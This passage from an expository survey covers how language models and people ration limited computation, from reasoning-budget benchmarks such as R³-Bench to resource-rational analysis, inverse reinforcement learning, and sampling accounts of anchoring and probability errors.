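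Some of this is excusable, since a model may have to start a problem to find out how hard it is. Ignoring the point values is harder to excuse, because reading them takes almost no computation. When Fan and colleagues assigned values from 1 to 15 at random, the correlation between a question's value and the tokens it received was 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths. Even in the longest exams, a question's position mattered far more than its value.

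The researchers also gave the models each question alone, with up to 40,960 tokens, and ranked the questions by points per token, giving no credit for those the model got wrong. In one set of 10-question exams, the questions the models worked on matched the top-ranked ones no better than a random choice would. About 32% of the reasoning went to questions the same model had failed even with the 40,960-token limit.

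The order of the questions could greatly affect a model's score. In some exams the easiest questions were worth the most, so a model that rationed its computation well would do them first. When Fan and colleagues put the hardest questions first in these exams, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower out of 100 than when the easiest came first. Most of the smaller models scored only slightly lower.

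Advising the models to plan made the open ones spread their work over more questions, raising their coverage of the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but it did not make them favour valuable questions. A further experiment divided the budget equally among the questions and had the model solve each one separately. When the models allocated the budget themselves, they scored 2.6 points higher than with the equal split on 5-question exams, 0.4 lower on 10-question exams and 5.0 lower on 20-question exams, where all seven models did worse. Solving questions separately also prevents them from interfering with one another, so poor allocation may not explain the whole loss.

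### R³-Bench

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. Each contest gives a model three easy problems, two medium and one hard, all at once, with a single budget to share among them. There are 50 contests each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. The budget limits output tokens when the model has no tools, and actions that do computation, such as running a program, when it does. It is set at either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

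To measure how good an allocation was possible, the researchers also ran every problem alone at five budget levels, five times each. This gave a success rate for each problem at each level. A program then tried all 46,656 ways of assigning a level, or nothing, to the six problems, and kept the one with the most expected successes within the budget. Six models, three domains, two budgets and the choice of tools or no tools make 72 comparisons. The best offline allocation beat the model's own result in 71 and tied in one. At the larger budget, the average numbers of problems solved out of six, taken over the three domains, were:

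| Model | Own, no tools | Best offline, no tools | Own, with tools | Best offline, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.30 | 4.78 | 4.23 | 5.36 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.86 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 5.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.05 | 3.33 | 4.09 | 5.07 |
| Hy-3 | 3.28 | 4.24 | 1.25 | 4.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.23 | 2.89 | 4.64 | 5.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.13 | 4.20 | 4.83 | 5.15 |

These gaps overstate how badly the models allocate computation. The offline program knows every success rate in advance, while a model in the contest has to guess. The program also benefits from luck, because it picks the levels that happened to do best in only five runs. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5 at each of two levels, the better of the two observed rates will average 0.62, so the program would appear to beat even a perfect allocator.

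The comparison with an equal split has a similar weakness, because it generously counts a problem as solved if any of its 25 separate runs succeeded within a sixth of the contest budget. Counted this way, the equal split beat three of the six models without tools at the larger budget according to the paper's abstract, but four according to its results section. The experiment by Fan and colleagues is a fairer test because they actually ran the models with equal shares.

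GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also ran with their thinking modes off, which made their token budgets very small. At the tighter setting, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract reasoning problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 15,500. Such a result is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would ration a long chain of reasoning. The only tie occurred when Claude Opus 4.8 could take only one action across six mathematics problems.

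Other results do not depend on the offline program. The problems were in random order, yet without tools every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. With the tighter budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output, while an equal share would be 17%. Prompt length does not seem to be the main cause of the lower accuracy. In a check on two models, showing all six problems but asking for only one lowered accuracy by about 1 point on average.

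Ten annotators read the records of 18,000 contests to find out why models working with tools failed to solve problems that the offline program would have spent part of the budget on. With the smaller budget, four of the six models failed most often because they had spent it on other problems. With the larger budget, four models failed most often because they stopped after partial progress. A larger budget did not always help. Hy-3 solved fewer mathematics problems with seven actions (1.56) than with two (1.80).

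Wang and colleagues then required three of the models, with tools and the tighter budget, to try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. In programming, this rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. These gains came from actual runs, so they are better evidence of poor rationing than the offline comparison. In the other two domains, the rule lowered the score in four of six cases.

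The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since a failed test shows that a program needs more work, while a quick look at a mathematics problem reveals little. Another possible explanation is the size of the budgets. The models had seven or eight actions in programming, enough to try all six problems, but only two or three in mathematics and abstract reasoning. In those two areas, the rule could only stop a model from using a second action on a problem it had already started.

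## Are human errors the price of using a limited mind well?

People also have to ration their thinking, and their judgments contain systematic errors that psychologists call cognitive biases. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people break the rules of probability theory and expected utility in predictable ways, and attributed this to fast but fallible heuristics. But avoiding an error takes time and effort, sometimes more than the improvement is worth. Resource rationality applies bounded optimality to minds. People are resource-rational if they use the cognitive strategy that best balances expected results against the time and mental effort it takes.

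### From rational analysis to resource-rational analysis

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed explaining behaviour as an adaptation to the environment people normally live in. His method, rational analysis, has six steps. The researcher specifies a person's goals, models the environment, and assumes as little as possible about mental limits. They then derive the best behaviour, compare it with the evidence, and revise the analysis if the predictions fail.

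In 2009, Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren gave a similar account of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Three tosses of a fair coin have eight equally likely outcomes. Four contain heads followed by tails, and three contain heads followed by heads. Someone who has seen many short sequences will therefore have seen heads followed by tails in more of them, even though heads and tails are always equally likely on the next toss.

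Rational analysis cannot explain errors that arise because people lack time or mental capacity, since it assumes hardly any limits. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, add those limits to the problem. They define the best heuristic h* for a person with brain B as

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }, taken over all h in H_B

Here H_B is the set of heuristics the brain can run, t is the time a heuristic takes, ρ is the mental resources it occupies, and λ is the value of using those resources for something else.

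Suppose a shopper can take the first product and get a utility of 6, compare prices for 10 seconds and get 8, or study every product for a minute and get 9. If each second spent reduces utility by 0.05, the three strategies yield 6, 7.5 and 6, so the shopper should compare prices. If each second reduces utility by only 0.01, they yield 6, 7.9 and 8.4, so the shopper should study every product.

This resembles Stigler's economics of information, but Stigler counted the cost of visiting shops and not the effort of thinking about what they sell. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have already mostly solved the equation and left people with simple rules, so the shopper doesn't have to solve it. Because those processes also have limited information, Lieder and Griffiths expect people's heuristics to fall somewhat short of the optimum.

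### The five steps, applied to moving dots

In a common laboratory task, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right. They earn points for correct answers and can answer whenever they like. A resource-rational analysis of this task goes as follows.

1. Describe the problem and its solution. The person has to infer the direction from noisy evidence.
2. Propose a class of algorithms the mind might use, with their costs. Here the person keeps a running total of the evidence for each direction and answers when one side leads by enough. The cost is time.
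3. Find the best algorithm in the class, which here means the lead that earns the most points per second.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

As an example of the third step, suppose that a clue arrives every tenth of a second and points in the right direction with probability 0.6. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and there is a 2-second break between judgments. The best policy is to answer once one direction leads by four clues, which gives a wrong answer 16% of the time and earns about 20 points in 100 seconds. Waiting for a lead of six reduces errors to 8% but earns only about 18.6 points, because each judgment takes longer.

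Lieder and Griffiths report that people in the experiments gather too much evidence before answering, so they make fewer errors than they should. This contradicts the usual complaint that people decide too hastily.

### Watching people plan

Researchers can rarely observe the steps of someone's thinking. Callaway and colleagues worked around this in 2022 with a task in which people had to click to see what they were considering. Each participant guided a spider through a web for three moves. Each of the web's 16 locations was equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a location revealed its value but took three seconds. The web allowed only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks, so the clicks showed much more about a person's planning than the route did.

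Before any click, every route is worth 0 on average. A participant who reveals one first step can take it if it is worth 5 or 10 and choose another route if it is negative. One click is therefore worth (0 + 0 + 5 + 10)/4 = 3.75 points, even if they stop there. If the click reveals a 10, looking at another first step cannot improve the choice, because no first step is worth more.

Callaway and colleagues treated planning as an MDP whose actions are clicks, as in the work on metareasoning, and computed the optimal policy. They compared it with a myopic policy and with 48 heuristic planners. Each heuristic planner used one of three search orders and any combination of four shortcuts, such as stopping at a good enough route or abandoning a route after a large loss. In four experiments, people changed their planning when the structure of the rewards changed, broadly as the optimal model predicted.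 No single heuristic planner could account for their behaviour.

But people preferred to inspect locations in the order they would visit them. Oh and Gobet note that this bias persisted where other orders would have worked equally well. It may be a habit from ordinary life, where people often have to imagine one step before they can see what could come next. Oh and Gobet also point out that the webs were small and moves always had the expected result. If moves could go wrong, detailed plans would often be wasted, so we can learn little from the experiments about how people plan under that kind of uncertainty.

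### Learning which strategy to use

A person with several heuristics needs a way to choose among them. In *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) argue that people learn to do this from experience. Their model chooses the strategy h that maximises

E[reward | problem, h] − γ E[time | problem, h]

where γ is the value of a unit of time. Calculating these expectations exactly would require running each strategy, so the model predicts them from features of the problem. It learns how much weight to give each feature from earlier attempts.

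When sorting a list, for example, swapping neighbouring items is quick if the list is nearly in order but slow if it is thoroughly mixed, while splitting the list and merging the sorted parts takes about the same time either way. People who remember only how well each method has worked on average will tend to settle on one. They can switch methods from one list to the next if they also notice how mixed each list is. According to *When to use which heuristic* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2015), two earlier theories, SSL and RELACS, can explain how people adapt when all the problems are of one type, but not this kind of switching.

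Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* reports that its model was the only one tested that could account for people's choices in a sorting task. In three further experiments on learning, people who at first thought too little learned to think more, people who thought too much learned to think less, and people learned to match strategies to problems. The model also reproduced earlier data in which participants used a rule based on very few attributes more often in an environment that favoured it. These results show that people adapt their strategies, but not that they end up with the best ones.

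In a related study, Lieder and two colleagues used a computer to search for the best strategies for choosing among gambles when looking at a payoff costs money. In one environment with seven gambles, they found a strategy that psychologists had not described before. A person using it looks only at each gamble's payoff for the most probable outcome, and takes the first gamble where that payoff is at least $0.16. In a later experiment, people often used this strategy where it was optimal, but on average their decisions were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

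### Why extreme events come to mind

People overestimate how often terrorist attacks, lottery wins and other extreme events happen, and give them too much weight in decisions. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) argues that this bias helps someone who can imagine only a few outcomes before choosing.

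Their example is Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. Playing brings a small thrill, worth 1, with probability 5/6, and death, worth −10⁹, with probability 1/6. If people imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability, they would have to imagine 51 games to be 99.99% sure of thinking of death at least once. For a one-in-a-million disaster, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have even a 50% chance of thinking of it.

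A better method imagines outcome o with a probability proportional to

p(o) · |u(o) − ū|

where ū is the average utility. This choice approximately minimises the error of the final estimate. In a gamble with two outcomes, the rule always gives each of them half of the imagined cases, so 14 are enough to be 99.99% sure of thinking of death. The person then corrects for having imagined it too often by giving each death less weight in the estimate. If they imagine one death and one survival, the correction gives the exact expected utility. Other small samples usually leave some error.

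The rule looks circular because it needs the average utility that the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues answer that memory can implement the rule if more extreme experiences leave stronger traces. Suppose a gambler has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once. If utility equals dollars and the gambler measures extremity from the average result, the win comes to mind as often as all the losses combined.

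Lieder and colleagues predicted from their model that the more extreme people considered an event, the more they would overestimate its frequency, and then found this correlation. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people who remembered extreme outcomes better also gave them more weight. The model predicted decisions from experience about as well as the best existing models, so fit alone gives little reason to prefer it. The correlation also doesn't show that the bias is useful. People could overestimate how often emotional events happen because such events are easier to remember and newspapers report them more often, whether or not the bias improves decisions.

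### Can the theory fail?

A critic can object that researchers choose the penalties after they have seen the behaviour. The dots example shows how easy this is. If people wait for a lead of six clues instead of four, we could conclude that they wait too long. Or we could suppose that a wrong answer bothers them as much as losing 2 points, although the experimenter deducts only 1. A lead of six is then optimal, so waiting for it no longer counts as a mistake.

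One way to prevent this is to fix the costs in advance. The experiments in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) use the clicking task and cross two prices per click with two ranges of rewards. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024), participants also pay for each click, and their score after these fees measures how resource-rational their strategy is. These fees improve on the three-second delays in the 2022 experiments, where the model had to estimate from people's behaviour how much they minded a click. The fees still leave out the effort of deciding where to click and remembering what the clicks revealed. Another safeguard is to estimate the cost in one condition and use it to predict behaviour in another.

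Different models can also fit the same choices. Lieder and Griffiths start from the observation that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, and they propose assuming efficiency to narrow the search. Recording people's mouse clicks narrows it further, but a task that makes people plan with a mouse may change how they plan. Even a good fit to the optimal policy doesn't show how people arrive at it. People cannot be solving an MDP with billions of belief states in their heads, and Oh and Gobet consider it a limitation of the work that it doesn't explain what people do instead.

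Some errors seem wasteful even after we allow for the effort of thinking. The people who waited too long for the dots lost both time and points, and the gamblers performed at least 12% below what was achievable. Lieder and Griffiths can reply that learning is limited too, or that a habit suits some other environment. If they could always add such an explanation, no error would count against the theory. Their fifth step partly guards against this by letting a researcher stop after reasonable attempts to model the limits and accept that people fall short.

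How much this damages the theory depends on what the theory is for. Lieder's précis presents resource rationality as a realistic normative standard and uses it to argue that people are less irrational than research on biases suggests. In their 2020 article, however, Lieder and Griffiths call it a methodological device and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Commentaries on that article questioned its claims about norms and human rationality, among other things. In their reply, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*, Lieder and Griffiths again describe a method for extending rational models to cognitive processes and to how those processes vary between people and change over time. Such a method can be productive even if people are often wasteful, but the claim that biases are mostly efficient needs evidence that people's strategies are close to the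 best available. So far, that evidence comes from small tasks with known payoffs.

In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) have since built a framework for economic models in which agents choose how much to remember and memory has a cost. The framework makes such assumptions explicit, but Benthall and Lujan do not test it on people.

### Can goals be read from mistaken choices?

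The slow answers in the dot task could mean that people want points and wait too long, or that they especially dislike errors and wait exactly long enough. Anyone who tries to infer a person's goals from behaviour faces the same ambiguity, including researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function behind observed actions so that a machine can optimise it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle the question. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer who sees the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

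Someone who chooses salad over cake could value salad at 1 and cake at 0, with a planner that picks the option with the highest reward. They could also value salad at −1 and cake at 0, with a planner that picks the option with the lowest reward. Both combinations of rewards and planner predict salad. The same reversal works for any policy, and there is also a planner that produces that policy whatever the rewards are. So every reward function is compatible with every policy. More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

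Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the second story. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the rewards takes only a few extra instructions, so the absurd pair is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible, such as a planner that copies the observed behaviour together with a reward of zero for everything. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of someone's biases needs a much longer program, because it must specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects that person's judgment of a price. This last claim is a conjecture. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair is very short.

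An assistant that makes no assumptions about the planner risks serious losses in practice. Whatever policy it follows, under some possible reward function it loses at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward function.

People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the two call normative assumptions, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which do not come from observation alone. Resource rationality could supply such an assumption. It would rule out the reversed planner, because someone who always picks the worst option is not using a limited mind well. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this would work in practice. It seems extremely difficult to carry out, and if the argument relies on evolution having made our thinking efficient, it wrongly treats human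 goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

### Adding a model of the person's limits

Many methods assume that people choose better options more often, with some random noise, as in softmax choice. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a case that this assumption handles badly. In one maze, an agent goes to an orange star instead of a blue one when both are easy to find. In another, where the route to the orange star is harder to work out but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. Softmax probabilities depend only on the value of each option, so they are the same in both mazes. An observer who allows for limited search can conclude that the agent still prefers the orange star but did not find the route to it.

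*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to interpret plans that fail. Its simulated agent explores a limited, randomly drawn number of future states, follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or something unexpected happens. An observer considers many combinations of goal and partial plan, extends each with the same kind of search, and gives more weight to those that match the agent's actions.

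In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent needs two more keys to reach a blue gem, but it uses its first key on a door that only brings it closer, and gets stuck. A perfect planner would not do this for any gem. Suppose a short-sighted planner would open that door half the time if it wanted the blue gem and 5% of the time if it wanted a red one. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the agent open the door raises the probability of blue to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. The mistake is good evidence of the goal because the observer has a model of how such mistakes happen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than a standard one based on inverse reinforcement learning, often with far less computation.

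Jacob and colleagues estimate the limit as well as the goal. If β is the amount of computation an agent uses, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = Σ P(β) · P(a | s, R, β)

and the method finds the rewards R and the distribution of β that best explain the observed actions. This is practical for anytime algorithms, because a search to depth 20 passes through every shallower depth on the way.

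Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. It recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the softmax model. They attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of the rewards, since the depths were right. The agents' goals were therefore harder to recover than their depths, even under ideal conditions, where the data came from the same kind of search that the method assumes. In tests on people describing colours to a partner and playing chess, the method predicted behaviour as well as the softmax model or better, and the estimated budgets were correlated with the players' skill.

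All of this is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because both methods assume a particular kind of search and an agent that tends to choose what its search rates highly. If we reversed the rewards and made the agent choose what it rates lowest, the model would fit the same behavior with the mazes and keys equally well. An observer can check part of the assumption by paying people to pursue a known goal, as the clicking experiments do, and measuring how they plan. To use those measurements when the goal is unknown, the observer has to assume that people plan the same way for themselves as for an experimenter.

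## How good is reasoning from a few samples?

Because exact Bayesian inference is intractable in general, psychologists who describe judgment as Bayesian have to specify how the brain approximates it. Computer scientists approximate it mainly by drawing samples, fitting a simpler distribution, or training a system on past problems to answer new ones directly. Each method produces characteristic errors, which psychologists can compare with the errors people make.

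### Three approximations and their errors

Sampling replaces a probability distribution with a few cases drawn from it. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel can imagine several traffic conditions, roughly in proportion to their probability, and take the route that is faster in most of them. An estimate from independent samples is right on average but varies from one attempt to the next. With k such samples, its typical error for a probability p is √(p(1 − p)/k), so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

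Drawing even one independent sample can be intractable. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead moves step by step through the possible answers:

1. Start from any guess.
2. Propose a random change, with equal chances of going up or down.
3. If the new guess is more probable than the old one, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. Repeat from step 2.

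Suppose someone's beliefs about the boiling point of water on Mount Everest follow a normal distribution around 70 °C with a standard deviation of 10, and their first guess is 100 °C. They always accept a proposed move from 100 to 90, but accept a move from 80 to 90 only 22% of the time. Each step compares just two guesses, so they never have to add up the probabilities of all possible answers, which is often intractable. In the long run, the sequence of guesses visits each value in proportion to its probability. If they stop early, their answers are biased towards 100 °C.

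Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions, such as the normal distributions, and finds the member q that is closest to the true distribution p. The usual measure of distance is

Σ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) )

This distance is large when q gives weight to values that p almost rules out, but it can stay small when q leaves out values that are likely under p. The typical error is therefore overconfidence. If p has two equally likely peaks at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, a normal curve on one peak has a distance of 0.69, while one wide enough to cover both has a distance of about 3.7. The method therefore settles on one peak and leaves out half of the probability. Running it for longer doesn't help, because no normal curve has two peaks.

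In amortised inference, a reasoner learns to go directly from evidence to answer, so the computation done during learning can be reused on many later problems. The answers can be badly wrong for problems unlike the earlier ones. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. A doctor in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease learns that a positive result means a 50% chance of illness. If the doctor moves to a screening programme where only 1% of people have it, the right answer is about 8%, but the learned answer is still 50%.

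### One sample or several?

Statisticians often use hundreds or thousands of samples, while people seem to use very few. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how many would be best if each takes time. Suppose that one of two options is right with probability p, and that the agent picks the option favoured by most of its samples. If q is the probability that this is the more likely option, the agent is correct with probability

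qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With p = 0.7, a single sample favours the more likely option 70% of the time, so the agent is correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Perfect reasoning would raise this only to 0.70. The table assumes that a sample takes one unit of time and compares actions that take 10 units with actions that take 100.

| Samples | Correct | Correct per 1,000 units (action takes 10) | Correct per 10,000 units (action takes 100) |
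|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 61% | 47.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | 65% | 38.2 | 60.7 |
| 9 | 66% | 34.8 | 60.6 |

When acting is quick, the time needed for two more samples is better spent on the next decision. Extra samples hardly reduce the number of decisions when acting is slow, and taking seven samples is then best.

An agent usually doesn't know p. If every value of p is equally likely, guessing is right half the time, one sample gives 67%, three give 70%, and perfect reasoning gives 75%. The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement. If wrong answers carry no penalty, one sample is best when acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as sampling. (Vul and colleagues put the lower limit at 2, but at that ratio guessing gives 0.25 correct answers per unit of time and one sample gives 0.22.) If a wrong answer loses as much as a right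 one gains, one sample is best up to a ratio of 9. Vul and colleagues think ratios near 10 are realistic for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation.

Smarter stopping rules, such as stopping when one option leads by enough, use about as many samples on average. As the number of options increases, the best number of samples grows roughly with its logarithm, and accuracy falls. In experiments where people choose their own pace, their response times and accuracy follow the same pattern.

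The calculation assumes exact, independent samples, which may take a lot of work to produce. It also assumes all errors are equally bad, so it does not apply to gambles like Russian roulette, where a few unweighted samples can easily miss the disastrous outcome.

### Do people decide this way?

If people decide from one sample, their choices should vary in proportion to the probabilities. In experiments where people repeatedly predict which of two outcomes will occur, many do predict each outcome about as often as it happens, although always predicting the more frequent one would earn more. Vul and colleagues estimated the number of samples behind the choices in 25 such studies. The estimates were higher in studies where better decisions would have earned more money, with a correlation of 0.61 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.81). This fits the idea that people think more when more is at stake, but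 the studies also differed in other ways.

Everyday predictions provide more evidence. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the Bayesian ones, and the spread of answers across people matched the whole probability distribution, as we would expect if each person reported one sample.

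Mozer, Pashler and Homaei offered a simpler explanation. Each person may remember only a few cakes and have no richer knowledge to sample from. The accurate distribution may appear only when researchers pool many people's answers.

Asking the same person twice can help separate the two explanations. Someone who knows only two cakes should make much the same error each time, while someone who draws fresh samples from wide knowledge should make a different error. One person's two guesses are less correlated when more time passes between them and when the person has a smaller working memory. Vul and colleagues take this to mean that people often reuse samples they still remember. Their own data on product prices were less clear. Each person's repeated guesses about, say, diamond rings varied much less than real prices do, which could come from reused samples or from narrow knowledge.

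### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. People then gave higher estimates of the percentage when the wheel had shown a high number. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation for this anchoring bias was that people start from the number and adjust too little.

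An MCMC chain that stops early behaves in the same way. Statisticians usually discard the first values of a chain, known as the burn-in, because they depend on the starting point. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, found that an agent can make fairly accurate decisions long before the chain has settled. If the chain starts at an anchor a, the right answer is x, and each step leaves a fraction r of the bias, the average estimate after t steps is about

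x + (a − x)rᵗ

If r = 0.8 in the Everest example, the bias is 30 degrees at the start, 9.8 after five steps and 3.2 after ten. If each degree of remaining bias and each step carry a one-point penalty, the best compromise between time and accuracy is to stop after nine steps, when the average estimate is still 4 degrees too high.

In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), Lieder and three colleagues fitted this model to earlier experiments. In one, people estimated 15 quantities after seeing a low or a high anchor, and the gap between the two groups' estimates was on average 48% of the gap between the anchors. The model gave 53%, but the researchers had chosen its step size and penalty for time to fit these data, so the close match is weak evidence for the model. The model also partly predicted which questions would produce the most anchoring, with a correlation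 of 0.62, which is stronger evidence.

The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, which holds that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that would fit the anchor, and that people base their estimate on those facts. Paying people for accuracy often failed to reduce the effect of anchors supplied by an experimenter, which seemed to count against the adjustment explanation. But Joseph Simmons and colleagues found in 2010 that payment does reduce the effect when people know which direction to adjust. The sampling model can explain this, because steps in both directions look plausible to someone very unsure of the answer, so extra steps bring little progress.

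Lieder and the same colleagues tested the model directly in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). People predicted when a passenger would catch a bus after seeing ten earlier departures. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. Depending on the condition, people lost 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, both, or neither. The first experiment, with 24 people in the analysis, provided no anchor. In the second, with 43 in the analysis, people first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time. The table shows how far they adjusted, as a percentage of the distance from the estimated anchor to the bus's actual departure.

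| Condition | No anchor provided | Anchor provided |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Penalty for error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Penalty for time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both penalties | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As predicted, people adjusted more when they lost points for errors and less when they lost points for taking time. High anchors also led to later predictions than low ones, an average of 12.1 minutes compared with 10.0.

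The percentages exaggerate the bias. Actual departures were partly random, so even a perfect reasoner would have overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, although carelessness could also have lowered the figures when accuracy earned nothing. People were not fully optimal either, since they still adjusted by about a fifth to a quarter when they lost points only for time and the best policy was to click at once without using the timetable. Because the experiments used only two levels of each penalty, they also cannot show whether people varied their number of steps gradually with the penalties or switched between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

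### Why naming examples changes a probability

People's judgments are often close to Bayesian when an experimenter lists the hypotheses, but people make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) explains this with a model in which people generate hypotheses one after another, each from the one before, and stop after a few steps. In this model, the wording of a question can change the answer by changing which hypothesis they start from.

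In a simplified example, a doctor judges how likely it is that an infection caused a patient's cough. The real probabilities are 30% for flu, 15% for a cold and 5% for all other infections together, so the right answer is 50%. The remaining probability is 30% for an allergy and 20% for asthma. The doctor has time to consider only three causes and compares their probabilities.

- Asked about "an infection", the doctor thinks of flu, allergy and asthma, and answers 30/80, or 38%.
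- Asked about "flu, a cold or any other infection", the doctor considers those two and allergy, and answers 45/75, or 60%.
- Asked about "malaria, typhus or any other infection", each with a probability of 1%, the doctor considers those two and allergy, and answers 2/32, or 6%.

All three questions ask about the same event. Psychologists call this kind of rewording unpacking. Dasgupta and colleagues asked people which objects a scene was likely to contain, and confirmed that unpacking could raise or lower the judged probability, depending on whether the named examples were typical. The experiments only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load, which should shorten the chain.

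An older account, Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, held that unpacking reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. This explains why typical examples raise the answer, but the original theory does not allow atypical examples to lower it. People might also take the named examples as a hint about what the question means. An experimenter could test this by having people read the examples in an unrelated task first. If the effect still appeared, a hint in the question could not be the cause.

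*Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2017) reports a related effect. When people answered two related questions about a scene, the wording of the first also influenced their answer to the second. The influence disappeared when the questions were unrelated, which suggests that people amortise inference by reusing earlier conclusions instead of starting afresh each time.

### Incoherent probabilities

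In 2016 Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater argued that a brain that samples doesn't need to represent probabilities, and that its judgments will therefore break the rules of probability. Suppose event A has a probability of 0.30 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.25. Someone who estimates each probability from its own five samples will judge "A and B" to be more probable than A about 29% of the time, although it can never be.

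Random variation can't be the whole explanation. If both estimates use the same number of independent samples, this error can occur at most half the time. But in Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, about 85% of people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

Jian-Qiao Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed a remedy in 2020, the Bayesian sampler. With few samples, raw frequencies are often 0 or 1, which is too extreme. A person who expects this can pull the estimate towards ½. If S of N samples contain the event, the estimate is

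(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β sets the strength of the pull. This makes each estimate more accurate on average, but the estimates no longer fit together. With N = 5 and β = 1, three mutually exclusive events that each have a probability of 1/3 receive average estimates of 0.38, which add up to 1.14. An event and its opposite still add up to 1 on average.

The model can also predict that most people make the Linda error, if they draw fewer samples for the combined event. Suppose A has a probability of 0.10 and gets five samples, while "A and B" has a probability of 0.05 and gets two. The average estimates are 0.21 for A and 0.28 for "A and B", so the less probable event gets the higher estimate. This explanation needs independent evidence that people draw fewer samples for combined events, since otherwise the modeller can choose the sample sizes to fit the error.

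Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already explained many of the same errors without a correction towards ½. In their model, people count remembered instances but misread each one with probability d, which gives an average estimate of (1 − 2d)p + d. With d = 1/7, this equals the Bayesian sampler's average in the example with five samples. The two models therefore agree on average judgments of simple events, but they make different predictions about conditional probabilities. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler fitted average judgments better. The models also predict different spreads of answers. The Bayesian sampler with five samples can never give an estimate below 1/7, while Costello and Watts's model allows an answer of 0. Which model fitted individual answers better depended on how many samples the researchers assumed.

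### When a short chain or a simple curve misleads

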